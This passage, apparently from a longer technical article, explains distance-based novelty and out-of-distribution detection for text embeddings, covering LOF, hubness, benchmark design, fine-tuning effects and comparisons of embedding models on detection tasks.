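Suppose three contracts lie at 0, 0.1 and 0.2 on a line, and three poems lie at 10, 12 and 14. With k = 2, a new text at 1.2 has a kNN distance of 1.1 and one at 16 has a kNN distance of 4, so the text at 16 looks newer by this measure. The text at 1.2 has a density of 1/1.05 ≈ 0.95. Its neighbours at 0.2 and 0.1 have densities of 6.67 and 5, which average 5.83, and dividing this average by 0.95 gives a LOF of 6.1. The text at 16 has a LOF of only 1.17, because a gap of 2 is normal among the poems.

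If the reference set contains more than k copies of a passage, where k is the number of neighbours used to compute the local outlier factor (LOF), the distances among the copies are zero and their density is infinite. Duplicates therefore have to be removed first. Even then, a trivial change to a standard contract can get a very high score, because the remaining versions lie so close together.

LOF's correction for unevenness does not always help. In a test by Sun and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with contrastive training, LOF wrongly accepted 40.1% of new images, compared with 11.1% for plain kNN distance. Contrastive training makes every class compact, which may have left little unevenness for LOF to correct, so the result is weak evidence about how LOF would perform on a mixed collection of texts.

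### Distances that are nearly equal

In high dimensions, distances tend to become nearly equal, an effect called distance concentration. *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?* (Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, 1999) is an early paper on the subject. The usual measure of the effect, described in *Local and Global Scaling Reduce Hubs in Space* (Schnitzer, Flexer and colleagues, 2012), is the standard deviation of the distances divided by their mean.

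The effect is easy to calculate for points whose coordinates are independent and follow a bell curve with variance 1. In 3 dimensions, two random points lie 2.26 apart on average, with a standard deviation of 0.95, or 42% of the average. In 768 dimensions, the average is 39.2 and the standard deviation is still about 1, which is less than 3% of the average. A point's nearest neighbour is then hardly nearer than the other points, and a little noise can change which point it is.

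Distances between embeddings of real text vary more, because the coordinates of these embeddings are not independent. In *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) compared passages by their last hidden states in five language models, using 50,000 passages of 20 words from each of three corpora. In the Pythia model, all distances between passages from a corpus of books were above 15, and only two were below 20. No passage was really close to another, but the distances were more spread out than in a simulation with independent coordinates.

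The important quantity is the effective dimension, the number of directions in which the vectors actually vary. Radovanović and colleagues tested this on 50 datasets by shuffling the values of each coordinate among the points. This kept each coordinate's distribution but removed the links between coordinates, which raised the effective dimension. For most of the high-dimensional datasets, the shuffling considerably worsened a related problem, hubness.

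### Hubs and antihubs

A hub is a point that appears on the nearest-neighbour lists of very many other points. Each point's list contains k neighbours, so the average point appears on k lists. In low dimensions most points appear on about k lists, but in high dimensions a few appear on hundreds and many, called antihubs, appear on few or none.

Radovanović and colleagues measured the imbalance by the skewness of these counts, which is near 0 when the counts are spread evenly around k and large when a few points have very high counts. For 10,000 random points from a bell curve and k = 5, the skewness was 0.1 in 3 dimensions, 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100.

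Hubs arise because some points are a little closer to the centre than others. In 100 dimensions, a typical point of this kind lies about 10 from the centre and averages 14.1 from the other points. A point only 8.6 from the centre averages 13.1 from them. That difference of 1 is slightly more than the standard deviation of a typical point's distances to the others, which is about 0.9. The more central point therefore appears on many nearest-neighbour lists without being especially similar to anything. In data with several clusters, hubs tend to lie near the cluster centres.

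The antihubs may be the greater problem for a novelty score, because they lie farther from the centre than most points and so have large kNN distances. Radovanović and colleagues generated 10,000 points uniformly at random, so there was no reason to expect outliers. They found that the gap between the largest and smallest kNN distances grew with the number of dimensions, which made some points look increasingly like outliers only because the dimension was high. A detector can wrongly flag ordinary texts as new for the same reason.

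Hubness also occurs in text embeddings, but its strength varies between datasets and embedding models. Nielsen and Hansen (2023), in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, tested four widely used embedding models. On 20 Newsgroups, a set of forum posts, the skewness with k = 10 was between 6.6 and 11.5. On AG News and on questions from Yahoo Answers, it was only about 2. All four models had trained on Yahoo Answers, which might explain the low value there, but the low value for news probably reflects the texts themselves. *Are we describing the same sound?* (2024) compares embeddings of words for piano performances and reports notable hubness in several models but much less in BGE.

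Blank posts, rather than high dimension, probably explain some of the hubs in 20 Newsgroups. The set includes 268 blank posts. Ten of them were each among the 10 nearest neighbours of more than 100 texts, while 252 were not among the 10 nearest neighbours of any text. If all blank posts have the same vector, they tie as one another's nearest neighbours, and the software may list the same ten every time. Deleting the blank posts would then remove these hubs.

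The hubs that Nielsen and colleagues found among hidden states are harder to dismiss. These passages appeared as neighbours of others with quite unrelated meanings, so a small distance to one is poor evidence that the model has seen anything similar.

### Corrections for hubness

The usual corrections for hubness make neighbour relations more symmetric. Local scaling, in the version that Schnitzer and colleagues use, divides the distance between x and y by √(μ_x μ_y), where μ is a point's average distance to its k nearest neighbours. Mutual proximity replaces the distance with the fraction of all points that lie farther from x than y does and also farther from y than x does. A hub may be the closest point to x, but many other points are closer to the hub than x is, so its mutual proximity to x is low. *scikit-hubness* (2019) describes a free software package for measuring and reducing hubness.

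Nielsen and Hansen added a method called f-norm. In each coordinate, it replaces the values with random draws from a bell curve while keeping their order, then divides every vector by its length. They combined this with mutual proximity and measured how often a nearest-neighbour classifier assigned texts to the wrong category. On 20 Newsgroups, the skewness fell to about 2 for all four models and the error rate fell by 7% to 9%, for example from 29.5% to 27.2%. On the other two datasets, where hubness was already low, the error rate hardly changed.

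Better classification does not guarantee better detection of new texts, because classification depends only on which neighbours are nearest, while a novelty score also depends on how far away they are. Mutual proximity is zero for any text that is farther from its nearest neighbour than every other reference text is from that neighbour, so a fairly new text and an extremely new one can get the same score. F-norm has a similar effect on individual coordinates. Among 10,000 texts, it changes the most extreme value in a coordinate to about 4, even if that value was originally 20 standard deviations from the mean.

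Local scaling loses less information about how far a text lies from its neighbours. If a new text lies at about the same distance r from all k of its neighbours, its scaled distance to a neighbour y is r / √(r μ_y) = √(r/μ_y). This scaled distance still grows with r, and it compares the text's isolation with its neighbour's, much as LOF does.

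## What detection benchmarks count as new

To compare Mahalanobis distance with nearest-neighbour distance, researchers need test texts already labelled as known or new. They usually label each text according to its dataset or category. The choice of datasets or categories mostly determines how hard the benchmark is.

### Two ways to build a benchmark

A far-OOD benchmark pairs two datasets. Researchers compute reference embeddings from the training texts of one dataset, then mix its test texts with texts from the other, which count as new. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) used the forum posts of 20 Newsgroups as the known texts and took new texts from seven other datasets in turn, including film reviews, image captions and requests to a digital assistant.

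A near-OOD benchmark splits the categories of one dataset into known and new. Liu and colleagues built one from the banking requests in CLINC150 and another from its travel requests. The known and new texts are then alike in length and format, and differ mainly in what the customer wants.

The result depends on which intents are held out as new. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) always held out weather queries and restaurant bookings from SNIPS, whereas Podolskiy and colleagues held out intents at random. A restaurant booking is easy to tell from a request to play music but would be harder to tell from a hotel booking.

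Papers also use the labels "near" and "far" differently. In *Detecting out-of-distribution text using topological features of transformer-based language models*, Pollano, Chaudhuri and Simmons (2023) apply "near" to articles from a different news publisher and "same-domain" to a held-out news category. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) adds a fine-grained level for cases such as medical conditions that look alike in images.

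### What makes a far-OOD benchmark easy

In one far-OOD pair that Liu and colleagues use, the known texts are film-review excerpts from SST-2, such as "Nelson's intentions are good", and the new texts are questions from another dataset, such as "Who was the first American in space?" Topic alone separates opinions about films from questions about space travel, and a program that checked for question marks would also do well.

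Topic helps a detector much less in a near-OOD pair. "What's my account balance" and "what are my bills this month" are both questions about a customer's money, so a detector has to distinguish them by which figure the customer wants. Liu and colleagues report that fine-tuned RoBERTa classified most requests about bills as requests about the account balance. Fine-tuned LLaMA usually got them right but failed on "what is the balance on my bills".

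Length can also separate two datasets. Zhang and colleagues scored texts by the probability that Llama 2 assigns to the whole text, treating low probability as the sign of a new text. With 20 Newsgroups as the known set and SST-2 as the new one, the AUROC was 0.008, because the new texts nearly always had the higher probability. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to length. The probability of a text is a product of one factor per token, so it shrinks as the text grows, and the 20 Newsgroups posts are much longer than the SST-2 excerpts. Reversing the sign of the score turns 0.008 into 0.992, but counting words would probably separate the two datasets about as well.

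Pollano and colleagues found a case where sentence form was enough. They ran texts through BERT and made graphs from its attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on every other token. They then added each graph's links one at a time, from strongest to weakest, and recorded when separate pieces joined and when loops opened and closed. The resulting numbers reflect a text's structure but little of its meaning.

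The known texts were headlines with summaries from HuffPost's politics and entertainment sections. Nearest-neighbour distance between these structural numbers detected IMDB film reviews with an AUROC of 0.940. One of the reviews it flagged most confidently was a timeline of laughs, smirks and yawns. The AUROC was 0.572 on items from CNN and the Daily Mail and 0.527 on HuffPost's business news. An item about a dust storm in Belarus was scored as familiar because its structure resembled that of an article about cuts to food aid. A score that barely reflects meaning can therefore pass a far-OOD test, so passing one is weak evidence that distance tracks meaning.

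### Pre-trained models in 2023

The best-known results on text come from two 2023 studies, which used models that are now several generations old. Uppaal and colleagues used RoBERTa without training it on the known texts, and represented each text by the vector of the special token at its start. With 20 Newsgroups as the known set, kNN distance and Mahalanobis distance both reached an AUROC of 1.000 on six of the seven new datasets. On the seventh, IMDB, they reached 0.988 and 0.990 respectively. IMDB reviews are long, like the newsgroup posts, so text length would have helped less in telling the two apart.

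Liu and colleagues tested LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, using the hidden state of the last token. Without fine-tuning, every model had an AUROC of at least 0.990 on the far-OOD benchmarks with either Mahalanobis distance or cosine similarity. The near-OOD AUROCs were lower, as this table shows.

| Parameters | Banking, Mahalanobis | Banking, cosine | Travel, Mahalanobis | Travel, cosine |
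|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.896 | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.887 |
| 13 billion | 0.905 | 0.903 | 0.942 | 0.922 |
| 30 billion | 0.895 | 0.910 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| 65 billion | 0.951 | 0.956 | 0.959 | 0.976 |

Liu and colleagues consider only the 65-billion-parameter model satisfactory. Even with that model, a cosine threshold that accepted 95% of the known banking requests also accepted 20% of the new ones, compared with 59% for the smallest model. They describe the improvement at 65 billion parameters as a dramatic surge, but the evidence comes from two test sets and one family of models. On both sets, Mahalanobis distance did slightly worse at 30 billion parameters than at 13 billion.

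The cosine score is the similarity between a new text and the most similar known text, so it ranks texts the same way as nearest-neighbour distance with k = 1 on vectors of length 1. Liu and colleagues found that, without fine-tuning, it had a higher AUROC than Mahalanobis distance in only 5 of 16 comparisons and a lower one in 10, though they call it superior to the other scores.

The cosine score's main advantage is that it works with few known texts. With one example per intent, the cosine score of a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B reached 0.905 on banking and 0.910 on travel, while Mahalanobis distance scored 0.5, which is chance. Mahalanobis distance requires a covariance matrix, which can't be estimated when each intent's only example is also its mean, because there is no spread to measure.

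Liu and colleagues attribute the strength of cosine similarity as a detection score to how LLaMA's vectors spread out. Random pairs of CLINC150 requests had an average cosine similarity of 0.47 in LLaMA-7B and 0.999 in RoBERTa-large, whose vectors crowd into a narrow cone. This crowding does not necessarily ruin detection, which depends only on the order of the similarities. In the same study, detection by cosine similarity in RoBERTa-large without fine-tuning scored 0.998 with 20 Newsgroups as the known set and 0.919 with SST-2. Crowding may therefore harm detection on some datasets but hardly at all on others.

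### What fine-tuning adds and removes

Fine-tuning on the known categories can raise or lower the AUROC, depending on what the new texts are. The table combines results from Uppaal and colleagues, who used RoBERTa, and Pollano and colleagues, who used BERT's summary token. Each cell gives the AUROC before and after ordinary fine-tuning as a classifier.

| Model | Known texts | New texts | kNN distance | Mahalanobis distance |
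|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 20 Newsgroups | RTE sentence pairs | 1.000 → 0.922 | 1.000 → 0.945 |
| RoBERTa | IMDB reviews | SST-2 excerpts | 0.967 → 0.865 | 0.996 → 0.893 |
| RoBERTa | Some HuffPost categories | Other HuffPost categories | 0.816 → 0.925 | 0.550 → 0.877 |
| BERT | HuffPost politics and entertainment | IMDB reviews | 0.680 → 0.771 | 0.799 → 0.814 |
| BERT | HuffPost politics and entertainment | CNN and Daily Mail | 0.875 → 0.947 | 0.897 → 0.949 |
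| BERT | HuffPost politics and entertainment | HuffPost business | 0.580 → 0.884 | 0.638 → 0.885 |

Fine-tuning improved detection most clearly on the held-out news categories, with both models and both scores. With RoBERTa, it made detection worse when the new texts came from another dataset.

Uppaal and colleagues explain both effects by the arrangement of the vectors. Before fine-tuning, the means of the 20 Newsgroups categories were on average 1.5 degrees apart, while a typical post lay 4.3 degrees from the mean of its own category. All the posts formed one cluster, well away from other datasets. After one round of fine-tuning, the category means were 91 degrees apart and a typical post lay 20 degrees from its category's mean. The posts now formed many clusters, and texts from other datasets fell between them. *Trust The Typical* (2026) still gives this explanation for the strength of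 pre-trained models.

Fine-tuning can move one kind of new text closer to the known texts and another kind farther away. Suppose a vector has two coordinates, one for format and one for topic, and the known texts are forum posts about hockey at (0, −1) and about space at (0, 1). An image caption about hockey at (6, −1) is 6 away from the nearest known text, while a forum post about motorcycles at (0, 0) is only 1 away. Format doesn't help tell hockey from space, so fine-tuning might shrink that coordinate to a tenth and stretch the topic coordinate fivefold. The caption would then be 0.6 away and the motorcycle post 5 away.

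This example applies better to nearest-neighbour distance than to Mahalanobis distance, which divides by the spread in every direction and so cancels any rescaling. But the Mahalanobis AUROC also fell on the RTE pairs, from 1.000 to 0.945, so fine-tuning must have done more than rescale the coordinates. It may have removed information about format or obscured it with other variation.

Detection worsened further with more training. On the RTE pairs, a version of RoBERTa that had first been trained to predict masked words in the known texts scored 0.955 with Mahalanobis distance after one pass through the data and 0.919 after ten. Uppaal and colleagues therefore recommend stopping early. The method of fine-tuning also matters. Liu and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B to write out the name of the category. Its far-OOD scores stayed at 0.993 or higher, and its Mahalanobis AUROC on the banking requests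 rose from 0.896 to 0.958. Distance-based detection was worse when they instead attached a separate classifier to the model, as is usual with BERT.

The results for BERT do not fit the claim that pre-trained models detect other datasets almost perfectly. Pollano and colleagues used IMDB reviews as their far-OOD set, yet kNN distance in BERT before fine-tuning scored only 0.680 on them. Topic probably explains much of this, because the film reviews were close to entertainment news in the embedding space. For example, one review asked for a television series on DVD, and the known text closest to it was an article about DVD reissues of classic films. BERT's summary token is also a poor sentence vector before fine-tuning, which would lower the score further.

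Fine-tuning raised the kNN AUROC for these reviews to 0.771, but it also raised the share wrongly accepted at the 95% threshold from 87.5% to 91.6%.

### Another publisher's news

More recent results on text confirm that a different dataset can be hard to detect. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) studied PEGASUS, a summarisation model, trained on XSUM, a collection of BBC news articles. They averaged each input's token vectors and computed distances from the averages of the known articles. Mahalanobis distance detected chat dialogues with an AUROC of 0.998 and Reddit posts with 0.986. For news from CNN and the Daily Mail, its AUROC was only 0.690, and kNN distance scored 0.543, barely better than chance.

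Averaging the token vectors causes part of the problem. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with texts of two tokens and vectors of two numbers. Each known text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each new text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Every text averages to roughly (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate known texts from new ones, although their tokens are easy to tell apart.

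AP-OOD replaces the plain average with several weighted averages and learns from the known texts which tokens to emphasise in each. It raised the AUROC for CNN and the Daily Mail to 0.975, so the token vectors already contained the difference. That difference might be little more than a publisher's habits, such as opening an article with its own name, and the AUROC does not distinguish these from unfamiliar content.

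The publisher can still affect the target model's output. Hofmann and colleagues cite an earlier finding that summarisers trained on BBC articles often output "All images are copyrighted" when given CNN articles. The operator of such a summariser would have good reason to flag a CNN report on an election, even though a reader interested in content would consider it ordinary news.

### Far features and different sources

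Li and colleagues argue that the whole approach confuses two properties of an input. Applied to distance scores, their argument has four premises:

1. A distance score measures whether an input's features, meaning the numbers in its vector, lie far from those of the known inputs.
2. OOD detection is the task of finding out whether the input comes from a different distribution.
3. Distance can settle this only if new inputs have different features from known ones and the score gives enough weight to the features that differ.
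4. Training a classifier on the known classes guarantees neither condition.

They conclude that such scores cannot reliably identify OOD inputs, however cleverly researchers refine the formula. Their experiments on features all use images.

A classifier's features can fail to distinguish new images from known ones even when it performs well on its own task. The classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy, but its features placed dogs among the cats, and the AUROC for detecting the dogs was 0.537. To measure this failure in larger networks, Li and colleagues used the features of four classifiers trained on ImageNet. They trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, to separate known from new images using labelled examples of both, which no real detector has. Even the oracle could not cleanly separate ImageNet images from those in ImageNet-OOD, which come from classes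 outside ImageNet's usual thousand. Li and colleagues treat the oracle's remaining error as irreducible for any score computed from those features.

"Irreducible" is too strong, because the oracle is a linear classifier and can miss differences that a distance would catch. If the known points lie at −5 and 5 on a line and the new ones at 0, no single threshold separates them, but nearest-neighbour distance does. In vectors with hundreds of coordinates, such arrangements are probably less of an obstacle, so the oracle is still a useful estimate of what the features contain.

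To test whether Mahalanobis distance gives enough weight to the right features, Li and colleagues found the main directions of variation across the known and new images combined. They kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever number gave the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. The features already contained the useful information, but the other directions had obscured it, as the 1,023 irrelevant coordinates did in the simulation by Ren and colleagues.

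Nobody could make this selection in practice, because it uses the new images. A selection made for one kind of new image also doesn't work for others. In one of the networks, keeping the 32 directions that suited ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that dataset but made it considerably worse for photographs of textures and photographs of plants and animals.

Describing the known data more accurately does not solve the problem either. Li and colleagues give an example in which known values follow a bell curve around 0 and new values a bell curve around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Scoring each value by its true density under the known curve gives an AUROC of about 0.855. A badly wrong model that places the centre of the known data far to the left gives about 0.921, but only because it treats every larger value as newer and the new values happen to be larger on average.

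The one experiment on language uses a classifier's confidence rather than embedding distance. Li and colleagues tested BART, a transformer, after training on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the 95% threshold, the confidence test wrongly accepted more than 95% of sentence pairs from another dataset, SNLI. But SNLI uses the same three labels as MultiNLI, so BART's confidence may have been justified. The experiment supports the claim that confidence fails to reveal a text's source, but it doesn't show whether that failure does any harm.

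### General-purpose text encoders

The fourth premise is about classifiers that learned only the known classes. Most text embedding models learned from a broad range of text, which required many distinctions that the known classes do not involve. The results of Uppaal and colleagues support this objection, since RoBERTa separated 20 Newsgroups from the RTE pairs perfectly before fine-tuning on newsgroups and less well afterwards. The failure with cats and dogs should therefore be less common for a general-purpose encoder.

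The weighting problem remains, and may be worse, because a general-purpose vector also records style, length, register and other features. RoBERTa's AUROC on the held-out news categories was 0.550, as one would expect if only a small minority of directions related to news topics. Fine-tuning raised it to 0.877, presumably by strengthening those directions.

Evidence from images suggests that scale alone does not remove either problem. Li and colleagues tested a very large version of DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder trained on a huge collection of unlabeled images. On ImageNet-OOD, the oracle's error was still above 5%. The best practical score did worse than the oracle, and selecting the relevant directions closed much of the gap. Nobody appears to have run the same analysis on text encoders, so the size of the two errors for text is unknown.

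One remedy is to estimate how probable the text would be if it were new. Li and colleagues point out that, by Bayes' rule, the probability that a text x is new is proportional to p(x | new) / p(x). Stretching the space changes a density but not this ratio.

Zhang and colleagues use a ratio of this type, though without embeddings. They divide the probability that a general language model assigns to a text by the probability from a copy fine-tuned on the known texts. With Llama 2, this ratio gave an AUROC of 1.000 on the far-OOD pairs they highlight, but at most 0.917 on CLINC150. Podolskiy and colleagues' method, which also uses the intent labels, reached 0.982 on CLINC150.

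The ratio relies on the assumption that new texts are ordinary language. On a collection of text messages, where much of the spam contained deliberate misspellings, the ratio from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 detected spam with an AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.960 for plain probability.

The best reply to Li and colleagues is that many users do not care where a text comes from. If a hospital's chatbot receives questions from a newly opened clinic, and patients there ask what thousands of others have asked before, the distance should be small, although a benchmark would count this as an error. The hospital needs to know the distance between features, and benchmarks are wrong to treat a text as new because it comes from a different dataset.

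This reply holds only when the embedding model separates the kinds of content that matter to the user. Mahalanobis distance failed to detect dogs as new to a network trained only on cats, aeroplanes and trucks. The hospital would have to test its detector on its own held-out categories, for instance by leaving all questions about drug interactions out of the reference set and checking whether they receive large distances. Because the useful embedding directions differ between kinds of new input, a detector that catches questions about drug interactions might still miss questions about pregnancy.

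## How the choice of embedding model changes the result

The same distance formula, applied to the same texts, can work well with one embedding model and fail with another. If the hospital leaves questions about drug interactions out of its reference set, one model may give those questions large distances while another gives them ordinary ones. Much of the difference comes from which texts each model learned to place close together.

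### What training fixes and what it leaves open

Most current embedding models learn from pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer, a title and its article, or two paraphrases. Training draws a batch of such pairs and applies a contrastive loss. For a text *a* with partner *p*, the loss is

loss = −log [ exp(cos(a, p)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(a, t)/τ) ]

where the sum runs over *p* and the other candidate texts *t* in the batch, and τ, the temperature, is a small constant such as 0.05. The loss falls when *a* moves closer to its partner or away from the other texts.

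The batch therefore determines which differences between texts affect their vectors. Suppose it contains a question about insulin, the answer to it, and answers about mortgages and football. The model can pick the right answer by topic alone, so recording whether the dose was 5 units or 50 barely lowers the loss. If developers add "hard negatives", such as the same answer with the wrong dose, the dose starts to affect the vector.

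The loss also depends only on gaps between cosines. Adding 0.1 to every cosine multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, which leaves the loss unchanged. Halving both τ and every gap also leaves it unchanged. Training therefore doesn't determine the cosine between two unrelated texts, or how much higher a paraphrase will score. Two models can reach the same loss on the same pairs but give those pairs quite different cosines.

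Some models also take a short instruction with the text, such as a request to represent its topic, and the same text gets a different vector under each instruction. Other models use one prefix for search queries and another for documents. If a detector embeds new texts as queries and the reference set as documents, the difference in prefixes adds distance unrelated to novelty.

The result also depends on the layer and the pooling step. If a text has 200 tokens and a change affects the vector of only one, mean pooling moves the text's embedding by 1/200 of that token's movement. Attention can spread the change to the other tokens' vectors, by an amount that depends on training.

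Finally, every model has a maximum input length. *TAD-Bench* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists limits for eight models, ranging from 512 tokens for BERT to 8,192 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model from Alibaba. If two contracts share their first 512 tokens and the software cuts off the rest, BERT gives them the same vector, even if their later clauses differ. The eight models produce vectors of between 384 and 3,072 numbers. A longer vector has room for more distinctions, but which distinctions the model makes depends on its training.

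### Sentence encoders and the target model's own hidden states

When a separate sentence encoder is used, the distance depends on the text, the reference set and the encoder, but not on the target model. Suppose two chatbots share a reference set, but only one can interpret a new drug's name. A question about that drug gets the same distance for both. To show the difference, the distance would have to be computed from the chatbots' own hidden states.

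Hidden states have the opposite weakness. If a chatbot overlooks the "not" in "do not take with alcohol", its hidden states for the sentence may be close to those for the version without "not". The distance would then be small even though the hospital needs a warning. A separate encoder that registers negation could detect the difference.

Hidden states also carry whatever helps predict the next word, including format, language and the last few words of the text. Two questions can have similar hidden states because both end in "Please answer briefly". A sentence encoder trained on paraphrases is more likely to ignore such an ending.

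Computing hidden states also requires access to the model's weights, which the developers of many commercial models do not release. The vectors for the whole reference set must be recomputed for each new version of the chatbot, whereas an encoder's vectors remain usable.

### Why raw cosines are not comparable

The crowding of vectors into a narrow cone is called anisotropy, and it raises the cosine between every pair of texts. To see how much, split each vector into a part *m* that all texts share and a part *e* that is particular to the text. Suppose that every *e* has the same length and is at right angles to *m*, and let r = ‖m‖²/‖e‖². If the particular parts of two texts have cosine c, the whole vectors have cosine

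(r + c) / (r + 1)

The table shows the result for three values of r.

| Cosine of the particular parts, c | r = 0 | r = 1 | r = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The embeddings a model produces can share a component that raises the cosine between any two texts. Let r be the squared length of this component divided by the squared length of the rest of the embedding, and let c be the cosine between two texts once the component is removed. A raw cosine of 0.95 corresponds to c = 0.9 in a model with r = 1 and to c = 0.5 in a model with r = 9. Real models differ by much more than this. Liu and colleagues measured average cosines of 0.47 for LLaMA-7B and 0.999 for RoBERTa-large, which correspond to r ≈ 0.9 and r = 999 if c averages zero. A threshold copied from one model to another can therefore easily accept every text or none.

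Centring removes the shared part by subtracting the mean of the reference embeddings from every vector. In the simplified case above, the cosine then becomes c. The order of the pairs stays the same, which is why crowding doesn't always harm detection. In real data the order can change, because the particular parts vary in length. Centring changes Euclidean distances only if the software then rescales the centred vectors to length 1. Otherwise, the mean cancels when one vector is subtracted from another.

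Whitening goes further. It also removes the correlations between coordinates and gives every direction a variance of 1:

w = Σ^(−1/2) (z − μ)

The length of the whitened vector w is the text's Mahalanobis distance. Nearest-neighbour distance between whitened vectors therefore combines the two main scores by measuring the distance to the closest known text with every direction weighted equally. This can keep a few high-variance directions, such as those for text length, from dominating the result. Like Mahalanobis distance, the combined score also magnifies noise in directions where the reference texts barely vary.

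Whitened distances still depend on the number of coordinates. The average squared distance between two random reference texts is twice that number, which is 768 for vectors of 384 numbers and 6,144 for vectors of 3,072. Rescaling also can't restore a distinction that the embedding model didn't record.

### Eight embedding models on the same detection tasks

Cao and colleagues ran eight anomaly detectors on the vectors of eight embedding models. They used six collections of texts, treated one class in each as anomalous, and removed texts from that class until it made up between 2.9% and 4.5% of the collection. Two collections contain spam among ordinary emails or text messages. Two contain false claims, one among COVID-19 news and the other, LIAR2, among statements that professional fact-checkers had rated. The last two contain hateful or offensive tweets among ordinary ones.

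The table gives the AUROC of kNN distance on four of the collections, after a search for the best settings. MiniLM and Stella are sentence encoders, and the models whose names begin with "text-embedding" are OpenAI's. For Llama and Qwen, which generate text, Cao and colleagues averaged the last hidden states.

| Embedding model | Numbers per vector | Email spam | SMS spam | COVID-19 news | LIAR2 |
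|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 768 | 0.771 | 0.566 | 0.847 | 0.659 |
| MiniLM | 384 | 0.967 | 0.354 | 0.841 | 0.725 |
| Stella | 1,024 | 0.935 | 0.345 | 0.903 | 0.688 |
| text-embedding-ada-002 | 1,536 | 0.951 | 0.354 | 0.909 | 0.792 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 1,536 | 0.964 | 0.229 | 0.940 | 0.787 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 3,072 | 0.912 | 0.170 | 0.954 | 0.769 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 0.932 | 0.539 | 0.867 | 0.724 |
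| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 0.917 | 0.267 | 0.844 | 0.663 |

Replacing BERT with MiniLM raises the AUROC on email spam from 0.771 to 0.967 and lowers it on SMS spam from 0.566 to 0.354. MiniLM has about a fifth of BERT's parameters and embedded the emails in 3.6 seconds, compared with 65 for BERT and 746 for Qwen.

No embedding model is best on every dataset. MiniLM ranks first on email spam but last on COVID-19 news, while text-embedding-3-large ranks seventh on email spam and first on COVID-19 news. The correlation between the two rankings is −0.07, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 unrelated ones. Results on email spam are therefore little help in choosing a model for COVID-19 news.

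Six of the eight values in the SMS column are below 0.5. Chance can't explain this, because with 144 spam messages among 4,969, random scores would give values around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.02. The likely cause is that the reference set included the spam. Cao and colleagues note that spam messages form compact clusters, so the nearest neighbours of a message about a prize are probably other messages about prizes, while an ordinary message to a friend may not closely resemble any other.

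If so, a model that places spam messages close together gets a worse result because of it. The vectors from text-embedding-3-large do distinguish spam from other messages, but the detector ranks the two in the wrong order. Its result of 0.170, the lowest, becomes 0.830 when the sign of the score is reversed, which is the best separation that kNN distance achieves in the SMS column in either direction.

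Clustering can't be the full explanation, since Cao and colleagues also found compact clusters in the email spam, where kNN distance works well. Deliberate misspellings, as in "oxyccontttin no script needeeed", may keep even similar spam emails farther apart than ordinary emails are from each other.

The choice of detector can matter as much as the embedding model. On SMS spam with text-embedding-ada-002 vectors, kNN distance scored 0.354, while ECOD, which checks how extreme a text is in each coordinate separately, scored 0.882. The detector's settings also matter. Llama's kNN score on the same dataset rose from 0.366 with the default settings to 0.539 after a search over settings. A larger k could have this effect, because the k-th neighbour of a spam message then lies outside the message's cluster.

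On tweets, every embedding model did poorly with kNN distance. The best AUROC was 0.642 for hate speech and 0.559 for offensive language. The second figure is barely distinguishable from chance because that collection has only 21 offensive tweets. In a two-dimensional plot of the vectors from text-embedding-3-large, one offensive tweet, "@USER #metoo are all racist!", appears in the middle of the ordinary ones.

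All these figures are somewhat optimistic, because the search for the best settings presumably used the labels, which a real detector wouldn't have. The hate-speech results for Llama and Qwen are also identical to four decimals for seven detectors, which looks like a copying error. Neither problem affects the contrast between BERT and MiniLM much. The benchmark has no target model, so it can't test the advantage of taking hidden states from the model under study. The fairly good results for Llama and Qwen show only that averaged hidden states can be usable text embeddings.

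### Rewritten texts and repeated answers

Changing a text's wording while keeping its meaning tests an embedding model more directly than comparing spam with ordinary mail, which differ in many ways at once. Frank and Afli (2026) did this in *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* with 32 existing datasets and 16 embedding models. They used Gemma 3, an open language model from Google, to paraphrase the texts, change their style or length, or translate them, then measured how much each embedding model's score on the original task fell. Human annotators rated the quality of the rewrites of English texts at 4.09 out of 5 on average.

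On the English datasets, the average score fell by 8.4 points out of 100, or by 4.6 without the translations. NV-Embed-v2, which ranked first on the original texts, dropped to fourth, and F2LLM-v2-4B rose from second to first. Larger models within a family scored higher, but most still lost around five points.

Some of the loss may reflect real changes in meaning. When people rated the similarity of sentence pairs from 0 to 5, paraphrasing both sentences changed the rating by 0.65 on average, though some of that change is ordinary disagreement between ratings.

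Frank and Afli also measured how far each rewrite moved a text's vector in one model, Jina-Embeddings-v5-Small. If the movement reflected only lost meaning, the best rewrites should have moved the vector least. For most kinds of rewrite, the rank correlation between movement and rated quality was only about −0.2. This suggests that the movement also reflected something other than lost meaning, but the test isn't clean. The annotators also judged how well each rewrite did what was asked, so a bold paraphrase could rightly get a high rating and still move the vector a long way.

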